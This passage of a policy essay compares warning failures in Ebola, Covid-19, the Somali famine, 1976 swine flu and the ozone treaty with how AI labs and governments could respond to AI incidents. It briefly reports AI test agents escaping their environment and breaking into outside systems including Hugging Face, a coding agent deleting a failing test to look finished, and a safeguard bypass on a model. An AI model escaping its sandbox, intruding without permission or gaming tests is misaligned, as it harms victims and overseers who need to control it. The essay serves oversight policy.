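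A memo to Chan on 10 June warned that declaring an emergency, or even convening the committee, "could be seen as a hostile act". Staff also worried about the economies of the affected countries and about the pilgrimage to Mecca. A WHO spokeswoman later denied that political considerations had played any part, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. But the outside experts whom WHO appointed to review its response called the delay unjustifiable (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015). They listed among its causes reluctance to challenge governments, worry about trade, and the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009.

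The fear of harming the affected countries was reasonable. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions beyond what WHO had recommended, which made it harder to get staff and supplies in. But the United States, Britain, France, China and Cuba also sent or promised help after the declaration. MSF thinks the world acted because Ebola had reached Westerners. That is only partly convincing as an explanation of the declaration itself, because only one of the three patients MSF mentions, an American doctor working in Liberia, had fallen ill by 8 August.

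The warnings were also less clear in spring than they look now. In March, MSF passed on reports of cases in Sierra Leone, but local investigators found none, and the country did not confirm its first case until 26 May. Liberia went three weeks without a new case, so MSF moved its team to Guinea. Someone reading the figures in mid-May could reasonably have thought the outbreak was ending. By early June it had passed the previous record of 425 cases, set in Uganda in 2000, so a lack of information does not explain the delay after that.

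*Costs and benefits of early response in the Ebola virus disease outbreak* (Kellerborg, Brouwer and van Baal, 2020) estimated how many deaths an earlier response would have prevented in Sierra Leone. It fitted a transmission model to each district's cases, then simulated starting the large international operation four weeks before its actual start on 1 October. The median result was 8,835 fewer deaths, and half of the model's runs fell between 3,766 and 16,316. The median is more than twice the number of deaths that Sierra Leone officially recorded, because the model assumes that most cases went unreported. The model also attributes the whole decline after 1 October to the operation, although people were changing how they buried and cared for relatives anyway. The estimate is for an earlier operation, not an earlier declaration of emergency. If Chan had declared an emergency in early July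 and governments had taken just as long to train and send people, the gain would have depended on how much sooner they started.

Even so, delay clearly did more harm as the epidemic grew. *Ebola in West Africa* describes a model from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which the number of cases at the peak roughly tripled with each month of delay. In late July, a traveller brought the virus to Lagos, a Nigerian city of 20 million. The government immediately traced contacts and enforced infection control, and only 20 people caught the disease. Nigeria had good laboratories, which Guinea lacked, and had been able to watch the epidemic in nearby countries for four months.

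### Covid-19 and the lost February

The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review commissioned by WHO's members, separates the time WHO lost in responding to Covid-19 from the time governments lost. WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan by three routes on 31 December 2019 and alerted every government on 5 January. On 20 January, Chinese experts confirmed that the virus was passing between people. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided over whether the outbreak was an emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

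The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the committee's hesitation probably delayed the declaration by eight days. Most governments then took far longer to act, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Many took concerted action only after WHO started calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after the declaration. By then, 114 countries had reported a total of 118,000 cases.

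The information was public throughout February, so slow emails and government secrecy cannot explain that month's inaction. The panel's first explanation was that many governments did not grasp the threat or know what to do about it. Its second was that, while the consequences were uncertain, waiting seemed less harmful than acting. This second explanation is the cost-loss rule applied with badly chosen numbers. The harm from closing schools and borders is obvious on the day a minister signs the order, but the harm from delay was still a guess and would multiply in a way that few ministers had experienced.

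The wording of the warnings also mattered. A declaration of emergency was the strongest signal WHO could send under the regulations then in force, which did not contain the word "pandemic". Governments and the public did not know this and waited for the more frightening word. The declaration also advised against restricting travel, and the panel complained more generally that the regulations put more weight on what countries should not do than on what they should. WHO could have told governments to assume from the start that the virus passed between people, as new respiratory viruses often do, but it chose to report the balance of the evidence so far.

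Some governments, including those of South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, acted early, although they received the same declaration as everyone else. The SARS epidemic of 2003 had hit East and South-East Asia hardest, and governments there had since set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak. In November 2025, Britain's official inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020, nearly half of the deaths in the first wave. That estimate concerns a week in March, when the epidemic was already large. Testing and tracing in February might have worked with much less disruption, but nobody can say how much of the pandemic it would have averted.

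### What the reformed regulations changed

Countries amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The United States had started the process, according to Burci (2026) in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most of the 196 parties (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). The United States and a few other countries rejected them, mainly on grounds of sovereignty, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries.

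The most visible change is a new level above the ordinary emergency. WHO's director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency" when a communicable disease is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt societies and economies. The outbreak must also require a rapid, coordinated response from whole governments, not just health ministries. The amendments also create a mechanism to direct money to countries that cannot yet detect and contain outbreaks, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*.

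The new level addresses the confusion of February 2020, because the word "pandemic" now has a legal meaning. It does little about the delay of 2014. The Ebola panel had asked for a level below the full emergency so that WHO could call for help early without declaring one, and the final text has no such level. Governments also remain free to ignore WHO's recommendations, even in a pandemic emergency, as Britain's Department of Health and Social Care assured parliament in *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025). A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, is incomplete. WHO (2026) reported in July that countries were still negotiating its annex on sharing virus samples and the benefits that come from them.

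The current Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows that an early emergency declaration doesn't guarantee control. WHO declared an emergency on 17 May 2026. Two days earlier, the African Union's health agency had counted 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths, according to WAM's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. A statement by the responding agencies in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) lists nearly 2,000 beds and about 100 partner organisations, and reports that responders have controlled the outbreak in most of the places where it began. But fighting keeps displacing people, health workers have waited for their pay, and teams follow up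 only about 80% of contacts when they need to reach 95%. The toll might have been higher without the May declaration.

### Somalia, 2010–2011

In August 2010 two forecasting services, one funded by the American government and the other run by the UN, warned that a La Niña weather pattern would probably bring poor rains to Somalia. The October rains failed. In March 2011 the American service warned that parts of the south could face famine if the next rains were also poor, which they were. Over eleven months the two services issued dozens of bulletins and briefings, mostly to donor governments that also paid for them. The UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July 2011, and most of the aid money arrived after that.

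Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated in 2013 that the crisis in Somalia killed 258,000 people by April 2012, more than half of them children under five. Roughly half died before the famine declaration. Earlier aid would not have saved all of them, because the armed group al-Shabaab controlled most of the south and had expelled many aid agencies.

Donors were afraid that their aid might reach al-Shabaab. The United States had listed the group as a terrorist organisation in 2008, so an agency whose food fell into its hands risked prosecution, and American aid had dropped steeply by 2010. The United States relaxed its position in August 2011, after the famine declaration. Rob Bailey, in a study for the London think tank Chatham House, found that donors also have a more general reason to delay. Officials who fund a response to a famine that never comes can be accused of wasting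 public money, but if they wait until starving children are on television, they share the blame with every other donor and so carry very little of it.

The famine declaration was a poor signal to wait for. Under the international scale, a famine requires, among other things, at least two deaths per 10,000 people each day, or 200 a day in a region of a million. This strict threshold prevents the term from being used loosely, but donors who wait for a declaration before paying will respond late. California's AI reporting law has the same flaw because it mostly requires reports only after actual harm.

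### Swine flu, 1976

Acting on a warning can also go badly. In early 1976 an influenza virus apparently related to the deadly 1918 strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died. The CDC identified the virus in February. In March its director, David Sencer, recommended vaccinating the whole country. On the 24th President Gerald Ford announced a plan to do so and asked Congress for $135 million.

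Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people by mid-December. The government then stopped the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 in all. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, and Sencer lost his job.

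Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the affair for the government in 1978. They found that experts had privately estimated the chance of a pandemic at about 2% to 20%, but that nobody had given Ford those figures. Even at 2%, spending $135 million makes sense if it would prevent more than $6.75 billion in losses, and a repeat of 1918 would have cost far more. Making the vaccine was therefore a good decision, even though the vaccine turned out not to be needed.

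Giving people the vaccine was harder to justify than making it. By October, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without any sign of the virus, so a pandemic had become less likely, but the vaccine's risk to healthy people had not changed. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for treating manufacture and injection as a single decision and for setting no date to reconsider. Sencer's side reasonably replied that influenza can spread across a country faster than nurses can vaccinate people, so a stockpiled vaccine might have reached them too late.

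### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The industry disputed this for years, though the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments adopted a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and further talks, but not to cuts. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third.

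In September 1987, 24 countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They did so before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Later amendments turned the cut into an almost complete phase-out, and every UN member has joined. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The response to the warning about CFCs was coordinated, but it took 13 years, which would be far too slow for an epidemic. It also had advantages that the Ebola response lacked. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Negotiators could build on the Vienna convention, and the decisive measurements came from people who did not sell CFCs.

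### Judging a warning after the event

Ebola, Covid-19 and Somalia are famous because the warnings came true. Suppose a source sends 100 warnings over ten years, its recipients ignore them all, and disaster follows ten. Ten inquiries will each find a clear warning that somebody disregarded. Nobody will hold an inquiry into the other 90, so a person who reads the inquiries will conclude that the source was always right, even though the official who received the warnings saw it be wrong nine times in ten.

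That official may still have been wrong to wait, since the cost-loss rule can justify tolerating 90 false alarms. But someone has to defend each of those alarms, as Sencer found. WHO had to defend its 2009 declaration against criticism after H1N1 turned out milder than many had feared and governments were left with vaccine they did not need. The Ebola panel found that this criticism contributed to the delay in 2014, which is unusually direct evidence that punishing one false alarm can delay the next true one.

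Successful warnings also distort the record, because a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never coming. Forecasters warned of famine in Somalia again in early 2017. Donors paid within weeks, and nobody declared a famine. Many people still died, but anyone judging forecasts by declared famines would count this one as a false alarm.

It is fairer to judge the recipients by what they knew on a given date. Doubt was reasonable in March 2014, because WHO was monitoring some 800 outbreaks a year and no earlier Ebola outbreak had been nearly as large as the one MSF feared. It was no longer reasonable in June, when the outbreak was already the largest on record. In Somalia the case for acting was strong by March 2011, when one rainy season had already failed. In January 2020 many ministers could recall five earlier declarations of emergency, none of which had led most countries to close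 their schools. That helps to explain their slow response in February, but the governments that remembered SARS drew on a more relevant precedent.

OpenAI's three signs before the Hugging Face breach should be read with the same caution. They look like an obvious sequence because we know what came next. Outsiders do not know how many similar alerts the company's staff investigated that spring and correctly set aside. A forum for AI warnings could avoid this hindsight bias by recording every warning when it arrives, with the sender's probability estimate, and later adding what happened, including when nothing did. After a few years, the records would show which labs' warnings and which kinds of alert deserve a fast response.

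### What carries over to AI

| Case | Who had the evidence | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 2014 | MSF, WHO staff and the affected governments | WHO, and governments with money and medical teams |
| Covid-19, February 2020 | Everyone | Each national government |
| Somalia | Forecasters independent of those in power there | Donors and aid agencies, where al-Shabaab let them in |
| Swine flu | Federal laboratories | The federal government and vaccine makers |
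| Ozone | University and government scientists | A few chemical companies, and the governments that could regulate them |
| Most AI incidents of 2026 | The lab | The lab |

The 1976 swine flu case is most like an AI incident, because the federal government had both the evidence and most of the means to act. It announced a national programme within six weeks of identifying the virus. A lab can act even faster, as OpenAI did when it began stopping its tests less than six hours after the alert of 19 July. But unlike a lab dealing with an incident involving its own AI, the government had not caused the outbreak and had no reason to play it down. When a lab wants to carry on, outsiders have no equivalent of MSF's field hospitals, where doctors could see for themselves that the official account was wrong.

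This makes the ozone case the most useful of the five for AI. Chemical companies controlled the remedy, as labs do, but not the measurements. If the only ozone readings had come from DuPont's instruments, governments would have found it much harder to agree on cuts in 1987. For AI, the nearest equivalents to independent ozone readings are outside evaluators with standing access to logs, and better ways of tracing agents from the victim's side. Evaluators also need access to the lab's uncertain cases. In 2014 Guinea passed on only laboratory-confirmed Ebola cases, which kept the reported total down even though none of the figures were false. A lab can understate its break-ins in the same way by reporting only confirmed ones.

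Affected countries also learned in 2014 that reporting an outbreak openly leads to travel bans. Labs can learn a similar lesson when regulators investigate the companies that report their incidents rather than those that don't. The Ebola panel suggested insurance that would pay countries that report an outbreak, to offset the economic damage. Insurance that paid a small AI company's clean-up costs only if the company told the victims promptly might work in much the same way. The payouts would probably be too small to matter to the largest labs.

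Forums for AI warnings can avoid one of WHO's problems from the start, because the "alert" in Gomez and colleagues' framework is roughly the level that the Ebola panel wanted and the health regulations still lack. An alert will work better if it includes a specific request. The January 2020 declaration called for "strong measures", but most governments took hardly any. A request such as "Search your logs for these addresses by Friday" is much harder to misunderstand.

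Of the lessons from epidemics, the case for putting speed ahead of almost everything else applies least well to AI. Ebola cases multiplied while officials hesitated, but the flaw in Australia's Medicare portal was no larger on its 88th day than on its first. Most AI incidents so far have been like the Medicare flaw, in that delay prolongs the risk without multiplying it. An agent that could copy itself from server to server would behave more like a virus, and so might a dangerous method that spreads from one group of criminals to another. The first question for whoever receives an AI warning is therefore whether the harm is growing, because spending a week checking the facts is ruinous if it is and acceptable if it isn't.

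## Who decides, and what responses can be agreed in advance

When harm from an AI incident is growing, somebody has to bring the right people together within hours and get a decision. The United States has the beginnings of a forum for this. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits, board oversight and regular meetings to set standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legal requirements. On 3 December the companies met members of the Super Intelligence Force and agreed on dates for some of these measures, such as hiring an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *US administration officials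 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

These commitments are mostly about preventing incidents. Published accounts of them include no rule about who can call an emergency meeting, who assesses the evidence, who decides, or what happens if the members disagree. The Future Society similarly points out that no federal plan covers what to do when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

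### One member to meet, a majority to act

Suppose a forum has five members. Each recognises a real emergency with probability 0.7 and raises a false alarm over a harmless event with probability 0.1, and they judge independently. The chance that exactly k of them raise the alarm is

C(5, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(5 − k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of five, and p is 0.7 for an emergency and 0.1 for a harmless event. Adding up the cases that satisfy each rule gives:

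| Members who must agree | Real emergencies caught | False alarms over harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 41% |
| Two | 97% | 8% |
| Three (a majority) | 84% | 0.9% |
| Four | 53% | 0.05% |
| Five (unanimity) | 17% | 0.001% |

The best rule depends on what the members are voting for. Suppose the forum receives 100 warnings a year and five are real emergencies. If one member's vote is enough to trigger a response, the forum misses almost none of the five but reacts to about 39 harmless events. If it needs a majority, it reacts to about one harmless event but misses 0.8 emergencies a year on average. The one-member rule is better if missing an emergency is at least 47 times as bad as reacting needlessly. That is easily true when the response is a two-hour call between duty officers, but much harder to believe when it is a halt to training at every lab, because the forum would order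 38 more needless halts a year.

Requiring unanimity is too strict. Each year, it prevents less than one more needless halt than a majority rule would, but misses over three more emergencies. It would be the better rule only if a needless halt were more than four times as bad as a missed emergency.

A forum can combine the two rules by letting any member call a meeting but requiring a majority for costly action. The meeting helps only if members learn something there. If they vote as they had already judged, the forum still catches only 84% of emergencies. Suppose instead that comparing logs raises each member's chance of recognising an emergency to 0.9 and cuts their chance of raising a false alarm to 0.05. A majority then catches about 99% of emergencies and acts on roughly 0.1% of the harmless events it discusses.

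NATO has a similar arrangement. Any member that believes its territory or security is under threat can call for consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty, but the allies need a consensus to act together. By late 2025, members had invoked Article 4 only nine times in 76 years, so letting any member call a meeting doesn't have to lead to constant meetings. But AI labs produce far more suspicious events than occur at NATO's borders, so a forum would have to group related warnings before calling a meeting.

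### Shared evidence and interested votes

Members of an AI forum would often read the same lab's report, so their judgements would not be independent. If they relied on it completely, they would all be right or wrong together, and every voting rule would catch 70% of emergencies and raise false alarms over 10% of harmless events. If they all followed the report half the time and judged independently the other half, a majority vote would catch 77% of emergencies and raise false alarms over 5.4% of harmless events, up from 0.9% with fully independent judgements.

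A victim's logs or an outside evaluator's tests would help, but adding more members who read the same report would not. For example, five officials who had only OpenAI's first email about the Medicare portal would probably all have believed that the company's model had taken no credentials. Members could also write down their judgements before the discussion, so that the most confident person doesn't decide for everyone.

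Conflicts of interest do the most damage when decisions must be unanimous. If one of the five members is the lab whose model the others want to restrict, and it always votes no, a unanimity rule detects no emergencies. Majority voting detects 65% of them, down from 84% without the conflict, and letting any one member call a meeting still detects 99%. The lab may be sincere, since it has more to lose from acting and so needs stronger evidence. Excluding it from the vote and requiring two of the other four members to agree would raise detection to 92%, but the false alarm rate would be 5%. The lab should still attend because it has the logs.

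Rival labs have the opposite temptation, because restricting one company's model helps the others sell theirs. This is a good reason to let labs help assess an incident but leave the decision on compulsory measures to officials. Engineers can judge whether an agent is still active and whether other labs have the same fault, but they have no special authority to decide whether stopping the agent is worth shutting down a service that hospitals use.

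The EU already separates these jobs to some extent. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the EU's panel of independent scientists can issue an alert about a model, after which the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. The European Commission has the power to restrict the model.

A forum also needs a rule for deadlock. Usually, nothing happens without agreement, which favours whoever wants to wait. The oil-importing countries that founded the International Energy Agency in 1974 agreed that emergency measures would take effect if members lost 7% or more of their oil supply, unless governments voted by a special majority to stop them. From 1991 onwards, members released emergency oil several times by ordinary agreement instead, so the automatic rule has been little tested. An AI forum could use a similar rule for measures that impose little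 burden, such as a request to search logs, which would go out within hours unless a majority objected. More burdensome measures could expire after 72 hours unless a majority renewed them.

### Responses and the power to order them

Most responses to an AI incident are much milder than switching off a model:

| Response | Main cost | Who can order it as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs for the same fault | Staff time | The lab; the EU can demand information about its models |
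| Replace passwords and access keys | Work and short interruptions | Whoever controls the affected accounts |
| Suspend a class of tests | Delayed research and releases | The lab, or a contractor that runs the tests; EU power is disputed |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | Lost revenue and disruption to customers | The lab; the European Commission within the EU; the US Commerce Department has used export controls |
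| Pause training | Lost ground to rivals | The lab; no government has a clearly established power |

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate" (the Commission's *Article 93* page reproduces the text). The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. Companies that refuse the Commission's requests risk fines under the act.

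Article 93 has no emergency timetable. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with companies and use formal powers where dialogue is not enough. This could work well for a flaw that persists for months, but an agent that is breaking into computers will probably finish before the dialogue ends. Staffing may slow the response further. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

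The European Commission's power over AI tests is uncertain. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the AI Act's rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market. Even on the official's reading, the Commission could not stop a badly sealed test before something escaped from it.

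### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July, which would give the US government explicit emergency powers. According to Buie-Moltz, they cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill. However, Lieu's draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 13 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked anyone.

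The draft would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users or shut it down. Officials writing the detailed rules would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order a company to act. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

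*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes kill-switch proposals for leaving unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. Lieu's draft is fairly clear about who decides but much weaker on when. The Secretary can give an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so strong evidence that one is about to happen is not enough. Yet the definition of an incident includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished. An order must be proportionate, which should prevent absurd results, but officials would still have wide discretion over minor faults.

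The draft also excludes incidents in "structured testing", which is how the Hugging Face breach began. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the public internet, and OpenAI could argue that they were still trying to solve it. The draft covers companies through the models they make available to others, but the model that did most of the damage was unreleased. The listed powers concern running a model and giving people access to it, and none mentions a pause in training.

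### A model withdrawn in an evening

The US government has already forced two models offline without a kill-switch law. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the government had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The government let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

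The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

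No independent party settled this before the order took effect. In Rozenshtein's view, the legal basis was plausible but unpublished. It is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The order also risked locking out foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

The speed was impressive, and a real emergency might require it. But a government that can act in 90 minutes needs an equally quick way to check whether it was right. An independent evaluator could have tested the bypass on Fable and a rival model over that weekend. If the order had expired automatically after a few days, officials would have had to consider the result. Amodei had argued that month for giving government the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with protection against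 favouritism.

Fear of such orders can also discourage reporting, as Laseter warned. A forum could reduce that fear by starting with measures that place little burden on a lab that reports promptly, and reserving compulsory withdrawal for cases where the danger continues or the lab refuses to act.

### Pauses that labs chose for themselves

Labs stopped work separately after their own incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted their hacking tests in July, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in November.

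A lab loses little by stopping a class of tests for a few days, so it will often do so without any agreement. A coordinated pause would have helped most with the contractor that several labs shared. Once Anthropic found the configuration error on 24 July, a forum could have asked all the contractor's clients to suspend only their tests in that environment until somebody confirmed that it was sealed.

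A pause also needs a condition for ending it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering the server takeover, and agents reached the public internet the next day. It would have been sensible to wait until someone outside the testing team had tried and failed to get out of the environment. That person could also have asked whether the agents were still exchanging messages.

Delaying training is much more costly. Anthropic could delay its own training, but no forum has the power to make its competitors do the same.

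### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly received a government request to stop a whole line of research. In the months before, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, according to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026).

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) sets out the confusing order in which the public learned about this. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday the NSA called for an immediate move to those standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies about older systems. It described a "significant threat", according to Arab News' *Tech companies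 call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, but a separate statement that day from the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that it was "a big deal" but that he could not give all the details. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

The messages were consistent, but this wasn't obvious. The weaknesses behind Wednesday's warning were in the old systems and were unrelated to Monday's attack, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. OpenAI and Anthropic explained this only on Saturday. A joint notice on Wednesday listing the systems to replace and confirming that the new ones were still safe would have prevented much of the confusion without revealing how to attack anything.

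*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies did not announce a suspension, but said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The White House circulated their statement, so it apparently accepted this outcome or at least chose not to dispute it in public.

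The labs argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that early discovery gives defenders time. Two labs found weaknesses separately within months, which supports their argument, since a third lab with similar models could probably do so too. The argument for a pause is that every weakness found is another secret to protect until people have replaced the old systems. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing their own by mid-2027, but American and British officials had set a target of early 2031 for the wider move, so somebody who stole the findings might have years to use them.

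A narrower pause could meet both concerns: the labs would stop looking for attacks on systems due for replacement but continue testing the replacements. Once the government has told everyone to abandon a system, finding another weakness in it adds little to the case for moving and creates another dangerous secret. Research on the new standards is more valuable because everyone is about to depend on them. The labs may already be doing something like this, but they have published too few details to tell.

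Neither the labs nor the NSA is an ideal judge. The labs benefit from continuing their research, and the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may prefer that few people know about a weakness. Cryptographers from NIST and universities could have assessed the findings in confidence and advised which research to stop. If a procedure for this had already existed, the labs and the NSA could have settled the matter before it reached the newspapers.

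### Money released by a flood forecast

Humanitarian agencies have tried to avoid the delays seen in famines by agreeing on their response before a disaster. In this approach, called anticipatory action, they decide which forecast will trigger the response, what money it will release and what each agency will do. When that forecast arrives, they can act without a new debate or appeal for funds.

The UN used this approach for floods along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in July 2020. It had set two triggers. Agencies would get ready if a severe flood was forecast about ten days ahead, and the UN would release the money if a five-day forecast showed water well above the danger level. Forecasts met the first trigger on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The UN's emergency fund provided about $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of more than 23,000 households,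 aiming to reach them before the flood peaked.

In a 2021 study, Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill, Stefan Dercon and Ben Brunckhorst compared recipients with similar households that the programme had not reached. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on expensive terms. Recipients were not chosen at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also mainly compared early cash with no cash, so it is stronger evidence that the money helped than that it helped more by arriving a few weeks earlier.

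Three features of the Bangladeshi scheme would be useful for AI. The preparatory step came before the expensive one. The trigger was a number from forecasters who had nothing to gain from delay. A false alarm would have wasted little, because poor families can use $53 whether or not the river floods. Saving logs and replacing passwords are also usually worth doing even if the incident turns out to be minor. Halting training is harder to justify in that case, so it needs a much stricter trigger.

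An AI version might have these two steps:

| Trigger | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| A lab has evidence that its agent probably entered an outside system without permission | The lab saves its logs, stops the test and tells the system's owner that day; other labs search for the same fault |
| A second lab finds the same fault, or the first lab cannot confirm within six hours that the agent has stopped | All labs suspend that class of tests until an outside evaluator has checked the repair |

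Unlike a river's level, an agent's behaviour is mostly visible only to the lab that runs it. The lab could avoid the trigger by looking less carefully or deciding that entry was not yet "probable". Victims and outside evaluators should therefore be able to set off the same response with their own evidence. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have done this without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

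### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) proposed how AI developers could respond when they find dangerous capabilities while testing their models. If a model failed a test, its developer would pause certain research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. The developers would then study the capability, add precautions and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between labs, a shared auditor or law.

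The idea directly addresses the free-rider problem, and it works before anyone gets hurt. But a developer knows that failing a test will stop its own research, which gives it a strong reason to choose an easier test. An outside auditor could prevent some of this. It is also hard to decide which work is "related". If a model can find weaknesses in cryptography because it is good at mathematics in general, a pause on related work could cover almost everything a lab does.

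Alaga and Schuett recognised that antitrust law could be an obstacle. In the United States, competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break the law even if their aim is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should not compete on price because cheap work could endanger the public. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so companies could not exempt themselves by arguing that competition was harmful. A court might be more lenient towards a short pause to repair a shared fault than towards a ban on price competition, but a lab's lawyers could not count on it.

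A lab can lawfully receive a warning and decide on its own to stop. Promising its rivals that it will stop when they do carries more legal risk, but that promise is what solves the free-rider problem. A forum in which competing labs vote on one another's research would look especially suspicious.

Congress could solve this with a narrow antitrust exemption for safety pauses that officials supervise. The government may also be able to use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out voluntary agreements the government has approved for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it would cover a pause in AI research. Labs could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan.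 Each of these options would take weeks or months to arrange, so it would have to be in place before an emergency.

### A weekly council

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a permanent federal forum. Technical leaders from the labs would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week to examine incidents, near-misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals was, and what to do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment giving the evidence for and against each scenario, what members did not know, and steps to reduce the risk.

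The assessment would go to one senior White House official with authority to order more government testing, convene an emergency response or bring the gravest risks to the president. Easterly argues that this requires no new agency or law. She bases the idea on CISA's earlier collaboration with technology companies, in which rivals shared sensitive threat information. But that collaboration lacked a regular schedule and someone responsible for acting on the results.

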